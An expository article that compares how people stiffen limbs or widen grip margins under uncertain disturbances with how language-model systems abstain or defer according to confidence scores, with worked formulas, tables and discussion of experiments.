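# Raising conservatism in proportion to uncertainty in biological and artificial agents

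## What uncertainty and conservatism mean, and how one can drive the other

A passenger standing in a subway train holds a pole and can keep the arm loose or tense it in case the train jolts. A language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to produce text, is asked for a researcher's birthday and told to give the date only if it knows it. It can output a date or "I don't know". In both cases, the sensible amount of caution depends on how uncertain the situation is. Researchers who study human movement have long worked on the passenger's problem, and designers of artificial agents (programs and robots that act on their surroundings) now want machines to adjust their caution to uncertainty in a similar way.

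Berret, Verdel and colleagues (2024), in *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, use the passenger to illustrate a theory of limb stiffening. People stiffen a joint by activating its opposing muscles at the same time, which is called co-contraction. The two pulls largely cancel, so the arm stays where it is but resists displacement more strongly. This burns energy, but the extra resistance is already in place when a jolt comes. That is useful because nerve signals are noisy and slow, so a correction that starts after the jolt may come too late.

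The birthday question comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The question has one right answer and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones, so a model that doesn't know the date will almost always be wrong if it guesses. If it declines to answer, it avoids a likely error but gives up a small chance of being right.

### An estimate, a rule and a response

Both cases have the same three parts. The agent needs an estimate of how unpredictable the jolts are, or of how likely the date is to be wrong. A rule turns that estimate of uncertainty into a degree of caution. The agent then acts on it by stiffening its arm or withholding its answer.

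In Berret and colleagues' theory, the estimate is the mean and variance of the disturbance (the outside force that pushes the arm off course), and the rule is the solution to an optimisation problem that weighs effort against displacement. Software that handles a language model's answers often uses a cruder estimate and rule. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a gate that acts on answers whose confidence score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

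Keeping the estimate, the rule and the response separate helps with diagnosis, because each can fail while the others work. A language model may output a wrong birthday because its confidence was too high, which is a failure of the estimate, or because the rule favoured guessing despite low confidence. Kalai and colleagues find such a rule in exam-style tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and declining earns zero, so a model that maximises its score will guess however good its estimate is. The response can also fail, as when tired muscles don't stiffen the arm enough, or when a language model adds "I'm not sure" to a false date and the user still copies the date into a form.

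### What conservatism gives up and what it protects

Conservatism means accepting a known disadvantage, such as effort, delay or a lower expected return, to make a bad outcome less likely or less severe. The passenger uses extra energy to avoid losing their balance. When the language model refuses to answer, it gives up the chance of giving a right answer to avoid giving the user a false one.

Economists have a compact way of writing such a trade. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, consider a person who would take 45 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The gamble pays 50 dollars on average, so this person accepts a premium of 5 dollars to be rid of the variability. A formula from finance values an option $x$ at

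$$U(x) = E(x) - \theta\,\mathrm{Var}(x),$$

where $E(x)$ is the average payoff, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ its variance and $\theta$ the person's attitude to risk. The gamble's variance is 2,500, so someone who finds the two options equally good has $\theta = 5/2500 = 0.002$. A $\theta$ of zero describes a person who looks only at averages, and a negative $\theta$ describes one who will pay for variability, as casino gamblers do. Variance is an awkward stand-in for danger, though, since it counts pleasant surprises as heavily as nasty ones.

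An agent can also be conservative without disliking variability. In the theory of Berret and colleagues, the best stiffness minimises an average cost, yet it still rises with the variance of the push. Stiffening takes the same effort whether or not the push arrives, but the displacement it prevents grows with the variance, so greater variance justifies more stiffness. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010) analyses a task where minimising average cost does not have this effect. A person steers a ball disturbed by random forces, and the task penalises both steering effort and final error. Stronger noise raises both penalties in proportion, so a controller that minimises average cost corrects an error of a given size equally hard at every noise level, even if it knows that level exactly. A risk-averse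 controller, which also penalises variance in the cost, corrects harder when the noise is stronger.

The definition allows an agent to respond to uncertainty by doing more, as the passenger does, or by doing less, as the language model does. Part of the reason for the difference is that the train moves whatever the passenger does, so the passenger can't stay safe by letting go of the pole and has to make an effort instead. The language model can decline the birthday question fairly harmlessly, at least when the user can look the date up elsewhere. Many artificial agents fall somewhere between the two. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that plan and use tools over many steps, and points out that stopping in the middle of a task creates its own problems, such as partial work and steps that the agent cannot reverse. An engineer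 can copy the structure of the passenger's mechanism but has to work out for each machine whether uncertainty should make it do more or less.

### Randomness, ignorance and the agent's own estimate

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give a probability of one half both to a fair coin landing heads and to "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". More study won't improve the forecast for the coin, but a dictionary will show that "kichwa" means "head". Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the situation aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic.

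An agent that has to bet at once can ignore the difference, since the odds are the same either way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the difference starts to matter when the agent can refuse, wait or gather information. Lin and colleagues apply this to language-model agents, which should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and search or defer (pass the decision to someone else) when a fact is missing. An agent cannot choose between these responses from a single uncertainty score.

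A standard formula makes the split exact. Take every model of the world that the agent still considers possible and weight each by its credibility. Write $\theta$ (no relation to the risk attitude above) for the choice of model and $y$ for the outcome. Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The right side is the sum of the average entropy of the separate models' predictions, which is the aleatoric part, and a term for how much those predictions differ, which is the epistemic part. For a fair coin, every candidate model gives even odds, so the total of one bit is all aleatoric. For "kichwa", two models have equal weight, and one gives "head" a probability of 1 while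 the other gives "tail" a probability of 1. Each prediction has zero entropy, so the total of one bit is all epistemic.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in real cases. Jolts look random to a passenger facing the back of the carriage, but someone who can see the track ahead can foresee many of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that two categories that overlap when a learner has one measurement per case may separate completely once it has a second. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, adds that definitions also differ, so an error due to a poor choice of model class is aleatoric under some and epistemic under others.

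Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data removes. The counterexample has two regions. All the training data come from one, where the labels are coin flips. In the other, a hidden fact fixes the label. A million more observations from the training region leave the uncertainty about the other region at one bit, while a single observation from the other region removes it. Similarly, a passenger could ride a smooth transit line for years and learn nothing about how a different line jolts. So the usual claim that more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty holds only if the data may come from somewhere new. This matters for any agent facing distribution shift, a difference between the situations it trained on and those it now meets.

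Variability in the world is also distinct from an agent's limited knowledge of it. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bakery whose croissants vary from one visit to the next. The paper follows economists in calling this variance risk, a word that in everyday speech usually means the chance of something bad. A customer who has eaten only one croissant also has a poor idea of the bakery's average, which is estimation uncertainty. If single croissants vary independently with variance $s^2$, the average of $n$ of them has variance $s^2/n$. Ten tastings therefore cut the estimation uncertainty to a tenth of what one tasting leaves, but the next croissant is just as variable. Work on human learning often calls the variability that remains after learning "expected uncertainty", and *A nonlinear relationship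 between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* lists aleatoric uncertainty, environmental noise and stochasticity as other names for it.

An agent can act only on its estimate of uncertainty, which may be wrong. A train passenger who overestimates how rough the ride will be stiffens unnecessarily, while one who expects a smooth ride may be standing too loosely when the train lurches. The track's actual unpredictability affects the passenger's stance only through what the passenger has learned about it.

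### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination describe how well a confidence score matches reality. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If $c$ is the score and $Y = 1$ marks a correct answer, perfect calibration means $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$ for every value $p$ that the score takes. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

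An example in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows how one of the properties can hold without another. A model gives two answers, one wrong and one right.

| | Score of the wrong answer | Score of the right answer | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.5 | 0.5 | perfect | 0.5 |
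| Overconfident score | 0.9 | 0.99 | poor | 1 |

The constant score is calibrated because half of the answers at 0.5 are right. But a gate cannot use it, since any threshold either lets both answers through or sends both to a person. The overconfident score averages 94.5 per cent when only half the answers are right, yet a threshold of 0.95 separates the true answer from the false one. A designer who takes the scores literally, and sets the threshold at 0.85 to get 85 per cent accuracy, will still let the false answer through.

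Alves and Vermeersch explain why poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration. A designer can repair calibration afterwards with a mapping that shifts the scores but preserves their order. Such a mapping can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Summary measures can hide this difference. The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome (lower is better), is 0.25 for the constant score and about 0.41 for the overconfident one, so the score that carries no information gets the better result. Mapping 0.9 to 0 and 0.99 to 1 lowers the overconfident score's result to zero. In practice, designers fit such a mapping to past answers whose correctness they know, and it can go wrong when new cases differ from the old ones.

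A passenger who expects the right number of jolts over the whole journey but holds their arm equally stiff throughout is calibrated but does not discriminate, so they waste effort on the straight stretches and are too loose on the bends.

### What "in proportion" could mean

The plainest reading of caution in proportion to uncertainty is a straight line: double the standard deviation of the disturbance, double the caution. The theory of Berret and colleagues predicts a different shape, and a simplified version of their stabilisation model shows where it comes from. A push of size 1 arrives with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise there is none, so its variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. A steady force cancels the average push. With constant stiffness $k$, and enough time for the arm to settle, the displacement that remains has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/k^2$. If stiffness costs $k^2$ and displacement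 costs $q$ times its variance, the total is

$$k^2 + \frac{q\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{k^2},$$

which is smallest at $k = [q\,\alpha(1-\alpha)]^{1/4}$. That is the square root of the standard deviation, up to a constant. Stiffness shoots up as soon as there is any uncertainty and then flattens. Berret and colleagues, who solve the full problem numerically, describe the curve as logarithmic.

The third candidate is a threshold, with no caution below some level of uncertainty and full caution above it. It suits binary choices, such as answering or declining. The table shows caution as a percentage of its maximum for each shape, with the threshold set arbitrarily at a standard deviation of 0.35.

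| Chance of a push | Standard deviation | Linear | Steep, then flat | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 60 | 77 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 87 | 93 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shapes differ most where the push is rare, and they also differ in how a faulty estimate affects the response. On the steep curve, a small mistake about a nearly predictable world changes the response a great deal. With a threshold, most mistakes have no effect, but one near the threshold flips the decision.

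The bottom row shows a limit of the analogy between the passenger and the language model. Caution should depend on how unpredictable the push is for the passenger's arm, but on how likely the answer is to be wrong for the language model. In this model of the arm, a push that is certain to come requires no extra stiffness, because the passenger can counter it with a steady force. The language model should still withhold a birthday that is certain to be wrong, because ruling out one date leaves 364 others.

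Picking a curve is easier than deciding when uncertainty should produce caution at all, and whether that caution should mean more effort, a wider margin, asking for help or not acting. Artificial agents learn their uncertainty estimates from data, so their designers also have to ask whether those estimates are reliable enough to drive any of these responses, especially in situations unlike the ones the agent trained on.

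## How people stiffen a limb when a push may or may not come

Muscles can pull on a bone but can't push it, so a joint needs at least one muscle for each direction. At the elbow, the biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it. A stronger nerve signal makes a muscle pull harder and also makes it harder to stretch. This second effect lets a person stiffen a joint without moving it, as the train passenger does before a jolt that may not come.

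### Torque from the difference, stiffness from the sum

Hogan (1984), in *Adaptive Control of Mechanical Impedance by Coactivation of Antagonist Muscles*, wrote the mechanics of the elbow as one equation. Let $u_b$ and $u_t$ be the activations of the biceps and triceps, each between 0 and 1, and let $\phi$ be the angle of the joint away from its middle position. The net torque, or turning force, is

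$$\tau = T(u_b - u_t) - K(u_b + u_t)\,\phi.$$

$T$ is the torque of a fully active muscle at the middle position, and $K$ is the stiffness that a fully active muscle adds. The first term depends on the difference between the activations and turns the joint towards the more active muscle. The second term depends on their sum and pulls the joint back when something displaces it. Raising both activations equally increases the sum without changing the difference, so the arm stiffens without moving.

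The table gives values for this, using the constants that Berret and colleagues chose for a simulated wrist ($T$ is 15 newton-metres and $K$ is 15 newton-metres per radian). The last column shows how far a steady extra push of 0.75 newton-metres would turn the joint.

| Muscle 1 | Muscle 2 | Net torque (Nm) | Stiffness (Nm/rad) | Turn caused by the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 14° |
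| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 9 | 5° |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 7° |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 12 | 4° |

In the lower two rows, the wrist supports a load. Adding 0.2 to both activations leaves the supporting torque at 3 newton-metres, but the same push now moves the wrist half as far.

A whole arm has many more muscles, and they don't sort neatly into opposing pairs. In *Muscle patterns underlying voluntary modulation of co-contraction*, Borzelli, Cesqui and colleagues (2018) therefore define co-contraction as any pattern of muscle activity whose forces cancel at the hand. They recorded 17 muscles, and force at the hand has only three dimensions, which leaves 14 independent ways to change the activity without changing the force. Participants pushed on a fixed splint to move a cursor in a virtual scene, and the cursor shook less the more they co-contracted. All of them managed to steady it, so people can deliberately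 raise co-contraction when they see a reason to.

### Why a quick correction may not be enough

Staying loose and correcting the arm after a push would take less energy than stiffening it in advance, but corrections take time. Armstrong, Deluzio and Scott (2025), in *Agonist-antagonist muscular co-contraction improves rapid corrective responses*, look for the fastest reflexes in a muscle's electrical activity 20 to 45 milliseconds after a push, and for slower ones up to 105 milliseconds. The muscle then needs more time to build up force. Zhang, Tessari and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning of task-relevant stiffness in multiple directions*, put the delay between sensing a disturbance and the mechanical effect of a spinal reflex at about 70 milliseconds. They compare this with the time from heel strike to a flat foot in walking, which is only about 100 milliseconds. A walker who waited to feel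 the ground before setting the ankle's stiffness would have little time left before the foot was flat.

Correcting more forcefully doesn't compensate for the delay. A person who reacts to where the arm was a moment ago will keep pushing after it has reached the target, and so overshoot. In the simplest model of this feedback, the arm returns at a speed of $c$ times the error it had $d$ seconds earlier. The error dies away only if $cd$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.6. Above that, each overshoot is larger than the one before. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, $c$ has to stay below about 22 per second.

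Hogan describes a choice between feedback, which uses little energy but is limited in strength by delay, and co-contraction, which has no such delay but uses energy for as long as it lasts. As evidence that muscles can steady a limb without feedback, he cites experiments in which monkeys that had lost all sensation from the arm could still hold a hand at a target while something disturbed it. He expected an intact nervous system to combine feedback and co-contraction.

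Stiffness accounts for only part of the benefit of co-contraction. Armstrong and colleagues had ten people hold a fingertip on a target, with the arm either relaxed or co-contracting at a set level, while a robot knocked the elbow with a 50-millisecond pulse. After 50 milliseconds, a period when the arm's inertia largely determines how it moves, the relaxed elbow had moved 9.6 degrees on average and the co-contracting elbow 8.5 degrees, or 11% less. At the furthest point the averages were 33.0 and 17.8 degrees, a reduction of 46%. Most of the difference therefore appeared after reflexes could begin to act.

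Armstrong and colleagues think that co-contraction also prepares the reflexes. A muscle that is already active responds more strongly to a stretch. When only one muscle of a pair is active, it tends to inhibit its opponent. Activating both reduces this inhibition, so both can help with the correction. Consistent with this, when only the muscle that the knock would shorten was active beforehand, the elbow overshot its target by 12.9 degrees on the way back, compared with 2.8 degrees under co-contraction with the same total activity. They acknowledge that mechanical and neural contributions are hard to separate in this kind of experiment, but the "stiffness" in simple models of the arm probably includes some contribution from reflexes.

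### From a balanced forearm to an unstable force field

Hogan worked out how a person should hold a forearm upright with the elbow on a support. Gravity makes this posture unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip. He minimised energy use plus the squared tilt, and deliberately left feedback out. With no disturbance at all, the best policy was to relax completely, since a perfectly balanced forearm needs no torque. Adding a random push changed the answer to activating both muscles equally. As he then made the push weaker and weaker, the best activation didn't fall to zero but to

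$$u = \frac{mgl}{2K},$$

where $m$ is the mass of the forearm and anything in the hand, $g$ is gravity and $l$ is the distance from the elbow to the centre of mass. At this activation, the stiffness of the two muscles together just matches the rate at which gravity's pull grows with tilt. So even the faintest unpredictable push moves the best policy from no stiffening to a substantial amount, because any small tilt would otherwise grow.

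The formula implies that a heavier load needs more co-contraction. Hogan checked this by recording biceps and triceps activity in two people who held their forearms at various angles, with and without a 5-pound weight. When they held the weight with the forearm upright, both muscles were clearly active. The biceps worked about as hard as it did to hold the unloaded forearm horizontal, even though an upright forearm needs almost no net torque. The demonstration was small and measured muscle activity rather than stiffness. Hogan noted that he couldn't rule out other explanations, such as the two muscles alternating very quickly.

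Etienne Burdet, who later co-authored the theory of Berret and colleagues, measured stiffness itself in an experiment he published with colleagues in 2001. Participants gripped a robot's handle and moved it in a straight line away from the body. The robot applied no force while the hand stayed on the line, but pushed the hand further out when it strayed. The further the hand had strayed, the harder the robot pushed. Early attempts veered left or right, but within a few hundred attempts the participants' paths were about as straight as they had been without the force.

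To find out how they did it, the experimenters had the robot briefly displace the hand in one of eight directions and measure how hard the arm resisted. The participants had learned to stiffen the arm mainly sideways, the direction in which it would otherwise have veered off course. Stiffness along the direction of movement had hardly changed, and the average force at the hand was about the same as before. The experimenters switched the unstable force off for these measurements and the participants didn't notice, so the extra stiffness must have been in place before the movement rather than added in reaction to the force.

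The force in that experiment followed a fixed rule, but participants couldn't predict its direction because their movements varied slightly between attempts and the robot amplified the variation. Berret and colleagues made the same point by simulating the upright forearm. When they removed the noise from the simulated nervous system, gravity alone required no appreciable co-contraction, but a randomly applied outside force still did. A person can therefore have reason to stiffen a limb because of unpredictability in either their body or the outside world.

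### A push that comes with a given probability

A steady disturbance doesn't need the same response as an erratic one. *A Computational Model of Limb Impedance Control* (2010), which links stiffening to uncertainty about the forces on a limb, gives the example of a person holding an umbrella. The person stiffens the arm when a sudden gust hits. If the wind then keeps blowing from the same side, the person gradually loosens the arm and holds the umbrella in a new position that allows for the wind.

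The simplest model in Berret and colleagues' theory contains both responses:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f - kx + \xi.$$

Here $x$ is how far the hand is from where the person wants it, $f$ is a force the person applies and $k$ is stiffness. The push $\xi$ has size 1 with probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise zero. The person has to plan $f$ and $k$ in advance, without knowing whether the push will come, and can't revise them afterwards. The best plan minimises the average of

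$$q_f\,x(T)^2 + \int_0^T \big(f^2 + k^2 + q x^2\big)\,dt,$$

subject to the hand being on target on average at the end, time $T$. Both kinds of effort are costly, and so is any displacement, with a weight $q$ along the way and $q_f$ at the end. In their simulations both weights are 10,000 and the task lasts five seconds.

The force $f$ can cancel the average push but not its variance, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest when the push comes half the time. Berret and colleagues prove that the best plan uses some stiffness whenever $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and none when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1.

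Their full solution needs a computer, but in the steady-state simplification from the previous section, with $f = -\alpha$, the best stiffness is $k = [q\,\alpha(1-\alpha)]^{1/4}$. If the push comes, the hand settles at $(1-\alpha)/k$, and if it doesn't, at $-\alpha/k$. At this stiffness, the penalty for stiffening equals the expected penalty for the remaining displacement. The table uses $q = 10{,}000$.

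| Chance of a push | Variance | Best stiffness | Displacement if the push comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 6.6 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% chance of a push, the variance is less than a fifth of its maximum, but the stiffness is already two thirds of its maximum. Doubling the variance raises the best stiffness by only 19%. This policy does not guard against the worst case. As the last column shows, a push with a 5% chance of coming moves the hand almost three times as far as one with a 50% chance, which is acceptable under the policy because it happens so rarely. The simplification also assumes that the hand has time to settle, which takes roughly $1/k$ seconds. At a 5% chance this is about a fifth of a second, so the assumption is safe except for extremely rare pushes.

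The amount of stiffness depends on details that the simple model leaves out. Muscles produce noisier forces when they work harder, and when Berret and colleagues add this noise to the model, the best stiffness generally falls because stiffening now creates some of the variability it is meant to reduce. Slight stiffness is then best even when the push is sure to come, because the force that cancels the push is noisy. Uncertainty about where the hand starts instead raises the best stiffness along the whole curve, so some stiffness helps even when there is no uncertainty about outside forces.

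Berret and colleagues also simulated an arm with six muscles reaching for a target 25 centimetres away. A 20% chance of a sideways force was enough to increase co-contraction. As the chance rose further, stiffness again increased quickly at first and then more slowly, though the early increase was more gradual than in the simple model. The prediction that stiffness rises with the chance of a force is therefore more robust than the exact shape of the curve.

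### Testing the prediction at the wrist

Berret and colleagues tested the theory on 16 people who wore a motorised exoskeleton on one wrist. Each person had to bend the wrist through 60 degrees to reach a target on a screen within a short time window, without overshooting. When the wrist had covered 90% of the distance, the exoskeleton could push it onwards with a torque that rose to 0.75 newton-metres over about half a second. A person who waited to feel the push would have corrected too late. Each person made 100 movements at each of five push probabilities: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

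Electrodes recorded activity in one muscle that bends the wrist and one that straightens it. The co-contraction index was the sum of their activity from 150 milliseconds before the push to 20 milliseconds after it began, or over the equivalent period if no push came. This period ends before a reflex could appear, so the index measures only what people did in advance. The analysis used the last 50 movements of each block, when people had adapted.

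People moved faster when the push was certain, averaging 506 milliseconds compared with 562 to 575 in the other blocks. This complicates the comparison because a faster movement needs more muscle activity to brake it. Berret and colleagues therefore also divided the index by the peak deceleration of each movement, and the table gives both versions. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and researchers customarily call 0.8 a large effect.

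| Comparison | Raw index | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain blocks against 0% | Higher in all three ($d$ > 0.99) | Higher in all three ($d$ > 0.94) |
| Uncertain blocks against 100% | Higher at 50% and 75% ($d$ > 0.72) | Higher in all three ($d$ > 1.2) |

People stiffened somewhat less when the push came every time than when it came 75% of the time, as the theory predicts. This is the most informative result, because if people simply stiffened more the more often they were pushed, they would have stiffened most at 100%. The raw index shows a smaller drop, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the analysis corrects for speed. Because the index is a sum, extra activity in only one of the muscles would also raise it.

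The order of the blocks is another possible explanation. Everyone did the 0% block first, the 100% block second, and then the three uncertain blocks in random order, so the uncertain blocks always came later in the session. Tired muscles often produce larger electrical signals for the same force, which could have inflated the index in those blocks despite the three-minute breaks. Practice could have lowered it, since co-contraction usually declines as people get used to a task. Repeating the 100% block at the end would have helped separate these effects from the effect of uncertainty.

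The experiment is also a weak test of whether stiffness rises in proportion to uncertainty. Pushes at 25% and 75% have the same variance, 0.1875, and pushes at 50% have a variance of 0.25, so the three uncertain blocks cover only two levels of uncertainty. Under the steady-state formula, the best stiffness differs by just 7% between those levels. Berret and colleagues report no significant difference among the uncertain blocks, which fits a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, but also fits a fixed increase in stiffness whenever the outcome is uncertain. They acknowledge that three values of the variance, counting zero, were too few to fit the predicted curve. Their simulation of the task matched the measurements well, but they had chosen its noise levels to reproduce the co-contraction at 0% and the overall success rate.

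A sharper test would use rare pushes, where the candidate curves differ most. When the chance of a push is 5%, the steady-state formula gives two thirds of the maximum stiffness, while a straight line in the standard deviation gives 44%. The test would need long blocks, because a person who makes 100 movements would feel only about five pushes and might not learn how likely a push is. The wrist experiment is good evidence that people stiffen when they can't tell whether a push will come, but weak evidence that they stiffen in any exact proportion to the uncertainty.

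In the 100% block, the push came every time, with the same strength and at the same point in the movement, so people could be certain of its strength and timing as well as its arrival. In other situations, a person may know that a disturbance is coming but not when. Zhang and colleagues studied this by having people push against a handle with a force of 15 to 25 newtons. After a random delay of half a second to two seconds, the handle suddenly gave way. The participants had to stop it at a target 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres further on, within half a second and without corrective movements.

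People couldn't time a counter-movement, so they set the stiffness of the arm beforehand. In the hardest condition, 25 newtons over 2.5 centimetres, the nominal requirement was 1,000 newtons per metre, but the task's tolerances for force and distance meant that about 660 was enough. Across conditions, people's average stiffness stayed close to the minimum that the tolerances allowed. Before the release, co-contraction of the wrist muscles followed the stiffness of the arm much more closely than it followed the force on the handle. This supports the theory's claim that people economise on effort. But the release was unpredictable in every condition, and the rules penalised corrections, so the experiment can't show how much of the stiffening the unpredictable timing caused.

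### What changes when the model includes feedback

The model of Berret and colleagues leaves out high-level feedback, the corrections that depend on the brain's running estimate of where the limb is and how it is moving. They expect it to overstate co-contraction as a result, since a person who can correct some of the displacement later has less need to prevent it. The wrist experiment reduced this problem by putting the push at the end of the movement, which left little time to react, but many everyday disturbances leave more.

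Planning stiffness and feedback together is mathematically harder, because each changes how useful the other is. In a project description for the French research-funding programme ANR *CRCNS*, a team that includes Berret wrote that no theory could yet account for force, feedback and stiffness at once. Berret and Jean (2026) take up this problem in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* and treat co-contraction as a complement to feedback.

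An earlier simulation suggests that co-contraction persists when feedback is available. Van Wouwe, Ting and De Groote (2022), in *An approximate stochastic optimal control framework to simulate nonlinear neuro-musculoskeletal models*, modelled a person standing with eyes closed on a moving platform. The simulated person received delayed and noisy signals from the ankles and from the balance organs of the inner ear. The program calculated the combination of constant muscle activity and correction strength that would keep the body upright with the least effort. The least-effort solution included some co-contraction, even though the model did not separately reward stiffness.

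The amounts of stiffening were small when the platform tilted, and slightly larger for a simulated person without working balance organs, who had less information to correct with. A stiff ankle makes the body tilt with the platform, while a looser one lets the body stay upright, so part of the best response to this unpredictable disturbance was to let the ankle move.

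## What sets the strength of the body's response

The wrist experiment of Berret and colleagues tested only two levels of uncertainty above zero, too few to show how caution grows as a disturbance becomes harder to predict. The relationship is clearer in grip force. Holding a can without dropping it takes a minimum force that depends on how heavy and how slippery the can is. People squeeze harder than that, and the excess is their safety margin. Burrows (2015) explains in *New research rethinks how we grab and hold onto objects* that researchers had assumed this margin was a fixed fraction of the minimum, like the safety factors engineers use.

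### A grip margin that follows the spread of the load

A fixed fraction works badly when some loads are more predictable than others. Suppose the load is normally distributed across lifts with a mean of 5 newtons, and the object slips whenever the load exceeds what the grip can hold. The table compares three ways of setting the margin for loads with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 newtons.

| Size of the margin | Margin, small SD | Slips, small SD | Margin, large SD | Slips, large SD |
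|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the average load | 2 N | 0.003% | 2 N | 16% |
| Two standard deviations | 1 N | 2.3% | 4 N | 2.3% |
| Three standard deviations | 1.5 N | 0.13% | 6 N | 0.13% |

With a fixed margin, the grip is tighter than necessary on the predictable load and too weak for the variable one on about every sixth lift. A margin proportional to the load's standard deviation makes a slip equally likely for both. Some robot planners use the same calculation to decide how far to stay from obstacles.

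Hadjiosif and Smith (2015), in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability*, tested whether people do this. Participants held a robot's handle in a pinch grip while making reaching movements. The robot applied a force proportional to hand speed, and the ratio of force to speed could change unpredictably between movements. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of this ratio was 0, 1.8, 3.6 or 5.4 newtons for each metre per second, with 50 movements at each level. At half a metre per second, the highest level gives a force with a standard deviation of 2.7 newtons.

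All eleven participants gripped harder as the force became more variable. The force they used to move the handle hardly changed, so they weren't simply expecting a heavier load. In the two most variable conditions, they were already gripping harder before the hand moved, which means at least part of the increase was preparation. A second version of the experiment, with smaller standard deviations and longer blocks, showed the same pattern.

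Hadjiosif and Smith also considered whether average grip could drift upwards in variable blocks without any estimate of variability. This would happen if a strong grip on one movement persisted into the next more than a weak grip did. They measured this carryover and calculated that it could explain at most a tenth of the effect.

The size of the effect suggests how wide the margin is. Write the grip as

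$$G = c\,(m + zs),$$

where $m$ is the expected load, $s$ its standard deviation, $c$ the grip that each newton of load requires and $z$ the number of standard deviations in the margin. Adding one newton to $m$ raises the grip by $c$, and adding one newton to $s$ raises it by $cz$, so the ratio of the two effects is $z$. Hadjiosif and Smith found that grip was about three times as sensitive to the standard deviation of the load as to its expected value. This corresponds to a margin of three standard deviations, or about one slip in 740 movements if the load follows a normal curve. The calculation assumes that people respond to the expected load with only the grip that physics requires. If they already add a cushion there, the true margin is wider.

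Keeping the chance of a slip constant isn't quite the same as minimising the average total of effort and damage. Suppose each newton of margin takes the same effort and each slip does the same damage. If someone's best margin is three standard deviations, it should fall to about 2.6 when the standard deviation triples, because each standard deviation of margin now takes three times the effort. The best margin in newtons still grows, but about 2.6-fold instead of threefold, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment with three nonzero levels.

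In either case, the margin grows much faster than stiffness does in the simplified model of Berret and colleagues, where doubling the standard deviation raises the best stiffness by only 41%. This is mostly because a slip is all or nothing, so the margin has to grow with the largest loads the person wants to withstand. The stiffness model penalises displacement gradually, so the best stiffness allows typical displacements to grow somewhat to save effort. To keep a hand within a strict tolerance with a fixed probability, a person would also need stiffness in direct proportion to the standard deviation, since displacement is the push divided by the stiffness.

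### Tightening the grip on a lighter object

This kind of margin leads to a mistake that a fixed fraction would not. In Burrows's example, someone lifts a box they expect to be full of rocks, but it is full of cotton balls. Lifting it lowers their estimate of its weight, but also shows that the estimate was unreliable, which widens the margin for the next lift.

Suppose a person lifting a box expects a load of 10 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A margin of three standard deviations gives a grip that can hold 11.5 newtons. The box turns out to weigh 4 newtons, so the person lowers their expectation to 8 but raises the standard deviation to 2. Their next grip can hold 14 newtons, although they now expect a lighter box. With this margin, grip increases after such a surprise if the standard deviation rises by more than a third of the fall in the expected load.

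Hadjiosif and Smith had the robot change the load and then hold it at the new level. After an increase, most participants' grip overshot before settling. After a decrease, grip first tightened, and Hadjiosif told Burrows that he knew of no earlier case of motor learning that started in the wrong direction. This is hard to reconcile with a margin based only on expected load, which would shrink as soon as people learned that the load was lighter. Something in the mechanism responds to the size of a surprise, whether the load is heavier or lighter than expected.

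### Unpredictable errors that stiffness can't prevent

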